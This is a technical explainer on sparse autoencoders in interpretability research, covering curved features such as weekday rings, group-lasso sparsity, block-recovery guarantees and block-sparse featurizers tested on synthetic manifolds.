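# Sparse Dictionaries That Recover Subspaces and Manifolds

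## How a standard sparse autoencoder represents a curved feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal state of a larger one, usually a language or vision model, into parts a person can interpret. Each layer of the larger network holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each text token or image patch. An activation has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. The SAE approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a single large, fixed collection called its dictionary.

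Each entry in a standard SAE's dictionary is a single direction. This suits a property that a network stores along a line, where only its strength varies. But some properties have other shapes. Language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, for instance, which does not fit on a line. Several groups have therefore built dictionaries with larger units, often borrowing from older work on sparse coding in signal processing and neuroscience. The case for these designs depends on how a standard SAE represents a ring.

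### Features, superposition and the autoencoder

A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this word is a month". The linear representation hypothesis claims that every feature is one-dimensional, meaning a single direction with a strength. It also claims that features behave linearly, so the vectors of features present together add up, and a more intense feature has a longer vector in the same direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that earlier writing had conflated these claims. He thought the second was much deeper, and it can be true when the first is false. For example, a network can add a point on the weekday ring to its other features and scale that point up or down, so that each day has its own ray from the origin.

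Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, challenged the first claim. They found rings representing days of the week and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that those models use such rings for calendar arithmetic. They also proposed that a feature should count as multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail the first condition, and a code with a separate axis for each dog breed fails the second. A circle passes the test, since one coordinate of a point on it determines the other up to sign.

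Whatever their shape, features outnumber the dimensions available to hold them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. When features are common, a network with two dimensions stores only the two most important. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, the network stores five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of cos 72°, about 0.31, so reading one picks up a little of the next, but this interference does little harm if the next is rarely present. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates the toy model as a compression problem, in which nearly orthogonal directions limit the interference.

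Researchers use an SAE to undo the packing. In the baseline form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, the network has two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + e)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation and x̂ its reconstruction. The encoder matrix E and the offsets c and e turn x into the code z, whose entries are the latents. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a latent is either off or positive. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one latent's direction, normally of length 1. Training minimises

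‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents and λ sets its price. The penalty turns most latents off for any given input, but it also pulls the active ones below their proper size, an effect known as shrinkage.

The TopK form avoids shrinkage by dropping the L1 term from the loss. Its encoder instead keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the others. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced this form for image data, and Gao and colleagues scaled it to 16 million latents on GPT-4. In both forms the encoder is amortised, meaning it computes the code in one forward pass instead of searching for the best code for each input.

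### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

One number locates a point along a direction. A subspace is flat and may have several dimensions. For example, locating a point on a plane through the origin takes two numbers. A manifold is a smooth set of points that may curve, and two dimensions describe it. Its intrinsic dimension is how many numbers are needed to locate a point along it. The dimension of the smallest subspace containing it is how many coordinates a linear decoder needs to represent that point.

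A circle has one intrinsic dimension but spans two, and a helix has one but spans three. The closed curve (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) also has one intrinsic dimension but spans four, and each further harmonic adds two to the span. Olah suspected that networks bend manifolds through extra dimensions like this to keep nearby points distinguishable. If so, what looks like noise after the first few principal components of a clean ring may be part of the feature.

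### The circle in numbers

Suppose a feature takes its values on the unit circle, and an SAE has N latents whose directions sit evenly spaced around it. Allow one active latent per input. An input at angle φ from the nearest direction gets the coefficient cos φ, and the error has length sin φ. The worst input lies halfway between two directions, where φ = π/N, so the worst error is sin(π/N). With twelve latents that is 0.26, a quarter of the length of the vector. Getting it down to 0.01 takes 315 latents. (For subspaces of more than two dimensions the count climbs faster still, as Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove with a covering theorem.)

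If two latents can be active at once, three directions are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly, because every point on it lies between two neighbouring directions and is a non-negative combination of them. Two directions are not enough, since their non-negative combinations cover only the wedge between them.

Three latents are enough for exact reconstruction, but they don't solve the training problem, because it includes an L1 penalty. Let z₁ and z₂ be the coefficients of the two decoder directions on either side of an input, and let ψ be the angle between the input and their midpoint. Matching the input's component along the midpoint gives (z₁ + z₂) cos(π/N) = cos ψ, so the L1 norm of the code is cos ψ / cos(π/N). This equals 1, the smallest possible for an exact code, when the input coincides with a decoder direction, and rises to a maximum of 1/cos(π/N) at the midpoint.

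| Latents on the circle | Worst error, one active | L1 cost at the midpoint, two active | Average L1 cost, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 1.035 | 1.023 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.009 | 1.006 |

Reconstruction is perfect in every row of the last two columns, so extra latents lower the loss only by reducing the penalty. The reduction shrinks quickly. Adding a fourth latent lowers the penalty by 0.38 on average, while going from twelve latents to twenty-four lowers it by less than 0.02.

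This calculation assumes exact reconstruction, but an SAE with an L1 penalty has some reconstruction error because shrinking the coefficients lowers the total loss. Dalili and Mahdavi analyze this case using a loss of half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm, with the best possible code for each input and negative coefficients allowed. For a dictionary of two orthogonal directions in the plane, the best code shrinks each coefficient by λ where both are active, which leaves an error vector of length λ√2 along a diagonal. Adding a third direction on that diagonal lowers the loss, because using a small amount of it reduces the squared-error term at a rate of λ√2 per unit of coefficient and raises the penalty by only λ per unit. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the argument to any new direction within any subspace of two or more dimensions, provided λ is not too large. The loss falls even though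 the new direction does not let the dictionary represent any new points. Their proof covers only the L1 loss, and they do not claim the result for TopK.

A limit on the number of active latents also favors having many directions around a circle. Engels and colleagues point out that if only two latents span the circle, both must fire on almost every input, while a dictionary with many directions around it can use fewer. On the unit circle, using one active latent instead of two raises the mean squared error by about 0.02 with twelve latents and 0.006 with twenty-four. Under TopK, the freed slot goes to another feature, so the total error falls whenever the slot reduces the error on that feature by more than the error on the circle increases. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct everything by placing directions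 densely in the space, but we would learn nothing from it about the space's structure.

Training does find these solutions on the unit circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and 4, 8 or 24 latents on points from the circle. The latents spread around it, each firing on its own arc, and the total loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew. When the points' distance from the origin varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at roughly two latents per dimension of the subspace. For a circle, that means four latents, a positive and a negative one for each axis.

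The threshold in the encoder may explain the difference. A latent that fires within 15° of its direction at radius 1 would fire within 61° at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5, so no fixed threshold makes it fire over the same arc at every radius. A TopK encoder with no offset ranks latents in the same order at every radius, so this obstacle would not stop it from tiling. Michaud and colleagues consider the varying radius more realistic, which agrees with Olah's picture of features as rays. They consider this the best argument against their worry that common manifolds will use up the latents of very wide SAEs.

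A latent with two coordinates avoids this trade-off. If its coordinates can be positive or negative, one such latent spanning the plane reconstructs every point exactly, at any radius, with one selection, so adding more directions in the plane doesn't help. But it requires two numbers per input, whereas a single narrow latent requires one.

### Many manifolds at once

A real activation would contain a point on the weekday ring together with points from other features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this the additive mixture of manifolds and write it as

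x = Σ mᵢ, with i in S and mᵢ on the manifold Mᵢ

where S is a small set picked from a large number of manifolds. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis in its one-dimensional form.

The model is a hypothesis, as its proponents say. Bhalla and colleagues adopt it so that they can prove theorems, and they admit that the word "manifold" is partly a hope. Their plots of Llama 3.1 8B activations show curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours, and moving an activation along such a curve changes Llama's output smoothly. This is decent evidence that the representations of single concepts can be curved. It is weaker evidence that whole activations are sums of a few such shapes, which is the part of the hypothesis that a dictionary relies on.

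*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same model and points out that any dictionary has to represent both which features are present in an activation and where the activation lies on each of them. For the token "Tuesday", the weekday ring is present and the position is Tuesday's. Only a few of the many features are present at once, so a sparsity penalty makes sense for selecting them. But most positions on a ring have two non-zero coordinates, and a standard SAE penalizes the second coordinate as if it were a second feature. Fel and colleagues conclude that the penalty should apply only to the selection, not to the coordinates.

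The argument also requires each manifold to lie in a low-dimensional subspace, which low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee. For example, a ring with ten harmonics is intrinsically one-dimensional but would need a unit with twenty coordinates.

### Splitting, tiling and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE divides one feature among several latents, typically as the SAE gets larger. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of a "math" latent splitting into latents for algebra, geometry and so on. They consider such splits often harmless because the pieces are still easy to recognise.

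In tiling, many latents cover one manifold, each active on a small piece of it, as with the twelve latents on the circle. Twelve latents on a ring of months could look like ordinary month detectors, and a person inspecting any one of them would have no reason to suspect that December is next to January on the ring. Bhalla and colleagues find that SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B do tile manifolds, but with redundant, overlapping latents.

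Feature absorption occurs when a feature's main latent fails to fire because a more specific latent represents the feature instead. In one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires there, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. This happens because the features form a hierarchy in which "short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using one latent for both. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four one-dimensional features in a toy model, so absorption does not require curvature, and a larger unit does not by itself remove the advantage of using one latent.

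### Larger units

The most direct way to enlarge the unit is to use a block, a set of decoder directions that the encoder switches on together, with free coordinates inside it. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers studied sparsity over groups of coefficients well before anyone applied it to language models. Mixtures of local linear models instead divide activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. Some designs use a latent to represent a position on a curved surface, and others read the activation with a quadratic form instead of a linear one. Another line of work learns transformations that carry one point of a feature to the next. The sparse manifold transform (2018) treats ordinary dictionary directions as landmarks on a manifold and learns coordinates for them. One can also keep the standard SAE and search for the latents that belong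 together, during or after training.

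## Sparsity over groups of coefficients

Regression had a version of the weekday-ring problem long before anyone trained an autoencoder on a language model. Suppose a researcher predicts crop yield from soil type. If there are four soil types, they enter the regression as three numeric columns, and the researcher wants to know whether soil type as a whole matters. The lasso, which is regression with an L1 penalty, selects columns one at a time. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, object that it therefore often keeps more variables than necessary, and that its answer changes when the researcher encodes the same soil types with a different set of three columns.

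Their group lasso puts the penalty on each group as a whole. In the notation of dictionaries, let D_g be the b directions of block g and z_g its b coefficients. The group lasso minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ_g ‖z_g‖₂

The sum runs over the G blocks, and each term is the ordinary length of one block's coefficients. This sum is called the L2,1 norm, and with b = 1 it becomes the L1 norm. Yuan and Lin credit the penalty to Bakin, who proposed it in 1999.

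### Why whole groups go to zero

Take one block with orthonormal directions and hold the others fixed. Let r be the part of x that the other blocks leave unexplained, and let s = D_gᵀr be its coordinates inside the block. Now move z_g a little way from zero. The squared-error term falls at a rate of at most ‖s‖, which it reaches when z_g moves in the direction of s, and the penalty rises at rate λ whatever the direction. If ‖s‖ is at most λ, no move pays and the whole block stays at zero. Otherwise the best code is

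z_g = max(1 − λ/‖s‖, 0) · s

This is the block soft-threshold operator. Ordinary soft-thresholding moves each coordinate λ closer to zero and stops at zero. The two operators differ because their penalties have kinks in different places. The L1 norm has a kink wherever any single coordinate is zero, so individual coordinates tend to become exactly zero. The length of a block has a kink only where the whole block is zero, so it does not push single coordinates of an active block to zero while the others stay nonzero.

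With λ = 1 and a block of two coordinates, the two operators give:

| Length and angle of s | s | Ordinary soft-threshold | Block soft-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at 0° | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 at 20° | (1.88, 0.68) | (0.88, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) |
| 2 at 45° | (1.41, 1.41) | (0.41, 0.41) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1.2 at 45° | (0.85, 0.85) | (0, 0) | (0.14, 0.14) |
| 0.9 at 45° | (0.64, 0.64) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

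The block operator keeps a point's angle and shortens it by λ = 1. Ordinary soft-thresholding moves the point at 20° onto the axis, which would change the day if the points lay on a ring representing days. It also deletes the point of length 1.2 at 45°, although it would keep a point of the same length on an axis. Both operators shrink the points they keep, and the block operator shortens every active block by λ.

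When blocks differ in size, Yuan and Lin multiply the penalty on a block of b coefficients by √b. Noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate gives s a length of about σ√b, so without the weight a large block would pass the threshold on noise more easily than a small one. To solve the full problem, they apply the operator to each block in turn and repeat until the coefficients settle. This usually takes a few rounds, but the computation grows steeply with the number of predictors. A dictionary would need such a run for every activation, which an amortised encoder avoids.

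### Independent subspace analysis

Vision researchers first used groups of coefficients to model cells in the primary visual cortex. Simple cells respond to an edge or stripe at a particular orientation and position. Complex cells also respond to a particular orientation, but their response changes little with phase, meaning where in the cell's window the light and dark stripes fall. The energy model, which Adelson and Bergen published in 1985, accounts for this with a small group of filters tuned to one orientation, each at a different phase. The cell's response is the sum of the squares of their outputs.

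For example, two filters can have the same window and stripe width, with a cosine pattern in one and a sine pattern in the other. If the window covers several stripes, a grating with contrast A and phase φ produces outputs close to A cos φ and A sin φ. As the grating slides past, each output swings between −A and A, but the length of the pair stays close to A. Both outputs fall once the pattern leaves the window, so the tolerance to shifts is limited.

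Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, learned such groups from photographs. They started from independent component analysis, which looks for linear filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. On natural images it finds oriented, localised filters that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. Independent subspace analysis divides the filters into groups and requires independence only between the lengths of the groups' output vectors, so outputs within a group may depend on each other.

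The model can be written as a probability for each image patch x. Let W be a square matrix with the filters as rows and z = Wx their outputs. Then

log p(x) = Σ_g log f(‖z_g‖²) + log |det W|

and training chooses W to make the sum of this over all patches as large as possible. The determinant stops the filters from shrinking to zero. If f(u) is proportional to exp(−α√u), a sparse choice, the first term is −α times the L2,1 norm, which is the group lasso penalty again.

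On natural images, the groups' lengths behaved like complex cells, with tolerance to phase and to small shifts. Some of this tolerance is built in, because the function f depends only on the length, so every angle within a group is equally likely by assumption. But this assumption does not determine which filters share a group. Training could have grouped filters with unrelated orientations, whereas on natural images it produced groups whose lengths are insensitive to phase.

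Fel and colleagues point out that independent subspace analysis discards the position inside the subspace to get invariance, while a block in their dictionaries keeps it. In a ring of weekdays, that position identifies the day, so pooling loses the useful information. Independent subspace analysis also uses a square matrix, which allows no more filters than input dimensions and so leaves no room for superposition.

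### When a block code can be recovered

When a dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, many codes reproduce the same activation, so it is not obvious that the right blocks can be found. Signal-processing researchers worked out conditions under which they can. Suppose x = Dz, where D is the dictionary and the code z has at most k non-zero blocks. Any other code for x with at most k non-zero blocks would differ from z by a non-zero code that has at most 2k non-zero blocks and that D maps to zero. So z is unique for every such x exactly when D maps no non-zero code with at most 2k non-zero blocks to zero.

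Uniqueness does not supply a way of finding z. Eldar and Bölcskei (2008), in *Block-Sparsity*, give a condition under which two practical methods succeed. It depends on how close the blocks come to one another. Give each block orthonormal directions, and let μ be the largest singular value of D_gᵀD_h over all pairs of different blocks. This is the cosine of the smallest angle between any two of the subspaces. It is 0 if all blocks are orthogonal and 1 if two of them share a direction. (Their own block coherence is this number divided by b.) The condition is

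k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

With μ = 0.1, for example, it allows five active blocks.

One of the two methods is block orthogonal matching pursuit. It scores every block by the length of D_gᵀr, where the residual r starts as x. It picks the block with the highest score, refits the coefficients of all the blocks picked so far by least squares, updates r and repeats. The condition comes from the first step. If the longest active code has length c, its block scores at least c − (k − 1)μc, because each of the other active blocks can lower its score by at most μc. An inactive block scores at most kμc. An active block is therefore picked if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which rearranges to the condition above. Later residuals are still combinations of the same k blocks and are orthogonal to those already picked, so the method finds a new correct block each time and finishes within k steps. The other method picks the code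 with the smallest L2,1 norm among all codes that reproduce x exactly, and it is guaranteed to succeed under the same condition.

Knowing the blocks can raise the number of active blocks that the recovery condition allows. Suppose each block has b = 2 coefficients and the largest cosine between directions in different blocks is 0.1. The corresponding condition for ordinary sparsity allows at most five non-zero coefficients, and therefore two active blocks. The block condition has a limit between two and five active blocks, depending on how the small cosines combine.

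If the directions inside a block are not orthonormal, the guarantee weakens. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, let ν be the largest cosine between two directions of the same block, and in the notation used here their condition becomes

k < ½(1 + (1 − (b − 1)ν)/μ)

With b = 2, μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, the five blocks fall to two.

All these results assume that D is known, that x equals Dz without noise and that the blocks have equal size. An interpretability researcher has to learn D from the activations, and none of these theorems shows that training will find the right one. The recovery guarantee also covers few active blocks when the dictionary is realistically wide. The squared cosines among N unit vectors in n dimensions add up to at least N²/n, so 4,096 blocks of size 3 in 768 dimensions must have μ of at least 0.06, which limits the guarantee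 to at most eight active blocks. Fel and colleagues allow 8 to 64 in the dictionaries they train on activations of that size, so the guarantee covers only the bottom of their range. It is a worst-case result, though, and most codes with more active blocks may still be recoverable.

An amortised encoder has a harder task than matching pursuit. If it computes every score D_gᵀx once and keeps the k highest, even the weakest active block must score higher than every inactive one, without residual updates. The same inequalities give k < ½(1 + q/μ), where q is the length of the weakest active code divided by that of the strongest. With μ = 0.1 and q = ¼, this guarantees correct selection only for k = 1.

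*Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) covers noise and codes that are only roughly block-sparse. Its recovery guarantee requires D to nearly preserve the length of every block-sparse code, a property called the block restricted isometry. The paper shows that certain random matrices have this property with overwhelming probability, but that result doesn't cover trained dictionaries, which aren't random. Eldar and colleagues note that computing the ordinary restricted isometry constants of a given matrix is NP-hard in general, so in practice nobody can check whether a trained dictionary has the block property. Coherence is easy to compute but gives a more pessimistic guarantee.

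### The number of active blocks as a prior

The L2,1 penalty is a convenient stand-in for a limit on the number of active blocks, written ‖z‖₂,₀. Fel and colleagues derive a penalty on ‖z‖₂,₀ from a simple model of how activations arise. Each block is independently active with probability p, and the coordinates of an active block are uniform over a b-dimensional ball of radius R and volume V. This is a spike-and-slab prior, with a spike of probability at zero and a flat slab around it. The activation is Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each dimension.

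The most probable code given x maximises the log prior plus the log likelihood. An inactive block contributes ln(1 − p) to the log prior and an active one contributes ln p − ln V, so switching a block on costs ln((1 − p)V/p). The noise contributes −‖x − Dz‖²/2σ². Changing the sign and multiplying by σ² leaves

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₂,₀, with λ = σ² ln((1 − p)V/p)

An active block incurs the same penalty wherever its coordinates lie inside the ball, as a ring requires. The penalty λ for activating a block is higher for larger blocks because V grows as R to the power b. With p = 0.01, R = 10 and σ = 1, λ is 7.6 for one dimension, 10.3 for two and 12.9 for three.

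These values are only a rough guide, because the derivation compares a probability at zero with a density over the ball, which makes λ depend on the units used to measure activations. Averaging over an active block's coordinates, instead of taking their single best value, replaces V by V/(2πσ²)^(b/2) when the ball is large compared with the noise. The units then cancel, and the three penalties become 6.7, 8.5 and 10.2. A block still incurs a single penalty for all its coordinates.

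A Gaussian slab instead adds a ridge penalty, proportional to the squared length of each active code. With no spike, a density proportional to exp(−α‖z_g‖) gives the group lasso exactly. This is the density that appeared above in independent subspace analysis.

Block sparsity is a prior matched to the subspaces that contain the manifolds, although Fel and colleagues describe it as matched to a sum of manifolds. The slab gives a point in the middle of the weekday ring the same probability as a point on it. The model also assumes that blocks switch on independently, which is false for features such as "short" and "starts with S".

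Minimising the penalised error exactly is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate it. They replace the count of active blocks with the L2,1 norm, pick blocks greedily, or keep only the k blocks whose codes have the largest norms. Block-sparse autoencoders build on the same approximations.

### Rotations inside a block

The flat slab is one choice among many, but any penalty on a block has to meet one requirement. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection of the block's b coordinates. Then

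D_g z_g = (D_g Qᵀ)(Q z_g)

so a dictionary with rotated directions and rotated coordinates describes the same point in the same subspace. A penalty that concerns the feature, and not somebody's choice of axes, must give z_g and Qz_g the same value. Since some rotation carries any vector to any other of equal length, the penalty can depend only on the length ‖z_g‖. Both ‖z‖₂,₀ and the L2,1 norm qualify. The L1 norm doesn't, because the point (1, 0) costs 1 and the same point costs 1.41 in axes turned by 45°.

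This freedom makes blocks harder to interpret. Training could have returned any rotation of a block's coordinates, so the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own, unlike a standard latent's direction. Only the block's length, its subspace and the shape that the codes trace inside that subspace are well defined.

### Overlapping and nested groups

So far each coefficient has belonged to exactly one group. If groups overlap, as in {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and the L2,1 penalty sets the first group to zero, coefficient 2 is removed from the second group as well, so only coefficient 3 can be nonzero. If each group instead has its own copy of coefficient 2, and the copies are added together, the active coefficients form a union of groups.

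Nested groups use the side effect on purpose. Suppose a parent coefficient stands for "starts with S", a child coefficient stands for "short", and the groups are {S, short} and {short}. Setting the larger group to zero switches off both coefficients, so the child can be active only where the parent's group is. This can discourage absorption. The token "short" has both features. If their directions are orthogonal and each has strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for separate latents and 1.41 for a single latent pointing along the sum, so absorption lowers the penalty. The nested penalty is √2 + 1 = 2.41 for separate latents and 2.83 for the absorbed one. The best solution in this small example still tilts the "short" direction about 17° towards the parent, but the parent's latent keeps firing. The researcher has to supply the hierarchy in advance.

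### What the researcher fixes beforehand

Methods that use ordinary groups also fix at least part of the group structure in advance. In Yuan and Lin's regressions, the design of the study determines which columns belong to each group, as with the three columns for soil type. Eldar and Bölcskei take the whole dictionary as given. Independent subspace analysis is closer to what is needed for a neural network, because it learns the directions and presets only the number and size of the groups. Fel and colleagues note that the classical subspace models preset the group size.

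Problems arise when the block size b does not match the number of dimensions a feature spans. A ring with one extra harmonic spans four dimensions, so with b = 2 it needs two blocks and counts as two active blocks instead of one. With b = 4, a plain circle leaves two dimensions of its block free, and another feature can occupy them. If that feature often occurs together with the circle, sharing a block lowers the number of active blocks, because one block then represents both.

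## Block-sparse autoencoders

In June 2026 Fel and colleagues used block sparsity to build a dictionary that can be trained on activations, which they named the block-sparse featurizer. Like an SAE, it has a linear encoder, a selection step and a linear decoder, but its selection step picks blocks of b directions instead of single latents. With b = 1 it is a TopK SAE whose latents may be negative. They tested it on vision models and suspect that applying it directly to language or video would be a mismatch, much as an SAE is a mismatch for a sum of manifolds.

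### From activation to active blocks

Fel and colleagues first multiply all activations by one constant, so that an activation of d numbers has a typical length of √d. The featurizer then processes each activation x in four steps:

1. Encode: a_g = E_g x + e_g, which gives b numbers for each of the G blocks.
2. Rank the blocks by the length ‖a_g‖.
3. Select: z_g = a_g for the k longest, and z_g = 0 for the rest.
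4. Decode: x̂ = Σ_g D_g z_g.

E_g is a matrix with b rows, e_g is a vector of b offsets, and the columns of D_g are the block's b decoder directions. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The encoder is amortised because it runs each step only once.

Suppose there are three blocks of size 2 and the encoder outputs (3, 4), (−4.5, 1) and (1, −1). Their lengths are 5, 4.6 and 1.4, so with k = 1 only the first block stays active, and it keeps both of its numbers. A rule that kept the two individual numbers largest in absolute value would keep −4.5 from the second block and 4 from the first. This would use the same number of coefficients but move the point in the first block from 53° to 90°, which would change the day if the block represented weekdays on a ring.

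Blocks that never rank among the top k get no gradient from the reconstruction error and can stay unused. Fel and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss, adapted from the one that Gao and colleagues used for SAEs. This loss trains the next k blocks in the ranking to reconstruct the remaining error x − x̂, and it has weight 1/k in the total loss.

### Vanilla, Grassmannian and Group Lasso

The featurizer comes in three variants, which share the linear decoder and differ mainly in how they compute the code.

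| | Vanilla | Grassmannian | Group Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Separate matrix and offsets | Decoder transposed, times one scale γ | Separate matrix and offsets |
| Active blocks | The k longest | The k longest | Those longer than a learned threshold |
| Number active | Always k | Always k | Varies with the input |
| Extra penalty | None | None | λ‖z‖₂,₁ |

In the Vanilla variant, the encoder and decoder are independent matrices, so the scale of a block is undetermined. Doubling a block's codes and halving its decoder directions gives the same reconstruction. The selection step compares code lengths, so a block could be selected more often just by having larger codes. Fel and colleagues limit this by keeping the Frobenius norm of each D_g (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) at most 1. This does not fix the scale of each direction inside a block. If one direction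 has length 0.9 and the other 0.1, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) rank equally, although the first contributes nine times as much to the reconstruction.

The Grassmannian variant removes that problem by making each block's directions orthonormal, so a code and its contribution D_g z_g have the same length. (A Grassmannian is the space of all subspaces of a given dimension.) The encoder is then γD_gᵀx, the projection of x onto the block times a scale γ that all blocks share. Training slowly moves the directions away from orthonormality, so Fel and colleagues restore it every 20 steps with a QR decomposition. The variant has half as many parameters as Vanilla, or 18.9 million instead of 37.8 million for activations of 768 numbers and 8,192 blocks of size 3.

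Fel and colleagues include γ to compensate for energy lost by tying the encoder to the decoder. The best γ for an input is 1 if the selected blocks are orthogonal. If two selected blocks coincide, the sum of projections counts their shared part twice, so the best γ on that part is ½. Because γ is a single number for the whole dictionary, it cannot correct for overlaps that differ from input to input.

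A free encoder can correct some of the errors a tied encoder makes when feature directions overlap. Take two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A tied encoder that reads the first feature along (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 of the second. A free encoder can read along (1, −0.75) instead, which gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Removing all interference this way is possible only if the features' dimensions add up to no more than the activation's, so under superposition a free encoder can reduce interference but not eliminate it.

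The Group Lasso variant applies the group lasso's block soft-threshold once per input, with a separate learned threshold for each block. This shortens active blocks, and rescaling the decoder cannot fully restore their lengths because shorter blocks lose a larger fraction. With a threshold of 1, for example, lengths 2 and 5 become 1 and 4, which are losses of a half and a fifth. The L2,1 penalty applies only when more blocks are active than a chosen target. Fel and colleagues call this schedule a practical device, and they compare this variant with the other two at the same average number of active blocks.

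Later researchers have not settled on one variant. Jerpelea and Ananthram, whose synthetic tests are described below, study only the Grassmannian variant, and a team working on robot models chose Vanilla.

### Signed codes

With a ReLU after the encoder, a block could produce only non-negative combinations of its directions, which fill a cone instead of the whole subspace. For two orthonormal directions, the cone is a quarter of the plane, so a block for the weekday ring would represent about a quarter of the ring correctly. For b orthonormal directions, the cone is 1/2ᵇ of the subspace, or an eighth for b = 3.

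The ReLU also makes the result depend on the axes inside the block, which are arbitrary. It turns the code (−0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which moves the point from 127° to 90° and reduces its distance from the origin by a fifth. If training had found the same subspace with its axes rotated by 90°, both coordinates might have been positive, and the ReLU would have left the point unchanged.

Adding directions can make up for the restriction to nonnegative codes. Three directions at 120° to each other reconstruct a circle exactly, and in general b + 1 directions are enough for b dimensions. But the length of the code then varies with position. A point of length 1 on one of the three directions has the code (1, 0, 0), of length 1, while a point of length 1 midway between two of them has the code (1, 1, 0), of length 1.41. The second point would rank above the first although both are equally strong.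 Even without extra directions, a rectified orthonormal block of size 3 can represent a ring displaced from the origin if all the ring's points lie within about 35° of the block's diagonal.

Fel and colleagues support the argument by modifying SMixAE, a rival design for language models that uses a leaky ReLU. Their version recovers the synthetic manifolds better, but they replaced both the rectifier and the selection rule, so the gain cannot be attributed to signed codes alone.

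Signed codes have a disadvantage for one-dimensional features. Unlike a ReLU latent, a signed latent can fire at positive values for one feature and at negative values for an unrelated feature, if the two never occur together.

### Recovering known manifolds

The features inside a real network are unknown, so Fel and colleagues first tested the featurizer on synthetic activations built from features they designed. The data contain 128 features in a space of 128 dimensions. Half are straight segments, and the others are circles, flat disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. These other shapes span two or three dimensions each. Together, the features would need about 237 dimensions to avoid overlapping, so the data are in superposition.

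Fel and colleagues centre each feature and rescale it to the same typical size. Without this step, the Swiss roll, whose coordinates run to about 14, would dominate the loss. A random orthonormal map then places each feature in the 128-dimensional space. Each data point is a noiseless sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen features. They train on 300,000 such sums and evaluate on another 100,000. Each feature is active in about 3,100 of the evaluation sums.

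To score a dictionary, they match each feature to the block whose firing best predicts when the feature is present. Let m be the feature's true contribution to a data point, m̄ its mean, and m̂ the contribution of the matched block alone. Over the data points where the feature is active,

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

This is the recovery R², and the reported score is its average over features. A unit that reproduced only one coordinate of a circle would score 0.5. The matching depends partly on when a block fires, but the R² does not penalise a block for firing on data points where its feature is absent.

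The three block-sparse variants scored between 0.93 and 0.97. The comparison SAE, the Vanilla featurizer with b = 1, scored about 0.53. Because no single latent could be expected to cover a sphere, Fel and colleagues scored the SAE on each feature using as many of its best-fitting latents as the feature has dimensions. Half of the features are segments, which one signed latent can represent exactly, so if the SAE did well on those, its score on the curved features must have been much lower than 0.53. An oracle that knows which four features are active, and the subspace of each, scored 0.99.

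One could not have predicted this success from the worst-case guarantees for block recovery. Among random three-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space, the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.4. At that value, the guarantee for scoring every block once covers only one active block, and here there are four.

The setup favours blocks in two ways. The data follow exactly the additive model that block sparsity assumes, so the test shows that training can find the right blocks when that assumption holds, but not whether it holds in a real network. Fel and colleagues also report each method at its best setting from a sweep over b, k and G. For Vanilla that was b = 4, k = 4 and G = 256, which gives enough room for every feature and matches the true number of active features, a number that a researcher working with a real model would not know.

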